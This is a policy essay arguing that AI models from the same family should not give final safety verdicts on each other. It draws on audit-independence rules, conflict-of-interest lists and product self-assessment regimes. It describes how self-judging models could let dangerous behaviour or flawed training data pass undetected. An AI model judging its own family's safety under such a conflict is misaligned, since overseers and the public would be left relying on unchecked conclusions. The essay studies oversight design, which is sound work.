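A developer's public conclusion that a powerful new model is safe to release is much closer to the audit of a listed bank. Millions of people may rely on that conclusion without being able to examine the evidence, and a mistake could harm people who never chose to use the model. The conclusion should therefore not come from a model in the same family.

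The ban should also cover judging whether training has removed a dangerous behaviour if the judge's model family generated the training data or the grades. An error in the data or grades can pass into the next model, and then into the data for the model after that. The ban should apply only to the final verdict, because the argument from auditing is no objection to models helping to train themselves as long as somebody else decides whether the training worked. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes one such method, SIGMA, in which models train on tasks and marking criteria generated from a written specification and judge the results themselves. One round improved the models' safety in tests and preserved their general ability.

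Smaller conflicts can matter too. elmerdata suggests that companies list the conflicted decisions in advance and check for them outside the model, as the US National Science Foundation does with reviewers who share an institution or a recent publication with an applicant. For an AI interviewer, the list would include any job that involves buying AI models, choosing vendors or managing the interviewing system. The model could still conduct the interview and write an assessment, but it would not score the candidate. Like the American list of forbidden audit services, this rule would not depend on the conflicted party noticing the conflict.

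Ghanem and Al-Bander go further and provisionally require a grade of at least 1 on each of their three scales, even for low-risk systems. This would rule out having a model audited by the same version of itself, whatever the risk. For safety-critical systems, they would also require that a third party appoint and pay the auditor, that the auditor's model come from another vendor, and that secure hardware produce the records. Even their minimum is stricter than IESBA's rules for small clients, which allow a firm to review some of its own routine work if it applies safeguards. That minimum seems excessive for routine internal checks, but it makes more sense for a document that a company calls an audit.

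Product safety offers a more lenient precedent. Brundage and colleagues describe how manufacturers in the European Union can declare that their own products meet safety rules if they test them against common standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility. Regulators spot-check products and can order recalls, and high-risk products need an outside assessor. People therefore rely on some self-assessments, but with agreed tests and a legally liable company behind them. Brundage and colleagues find no accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing the most advanced AI systems, so this precedent does not yet apply to them. If such criteria appear, self-assessment could become acceptable for more kinds of system.

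Someone other than the developer would have to decide which assessments fall under the ban. IESBA lets national bodies define its categories more precisely, including by size. Illinois has set a threshold based on computing power and revenue for its annual audits of AI developers. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it would miss a small company whose model decides which hospital patients a doctor sees first. IESBA's list avoids this problem by including every bank and insurer that serves the public, unless national rules exempt it. A list for AI would need to name certain uses as well as the largest developers.
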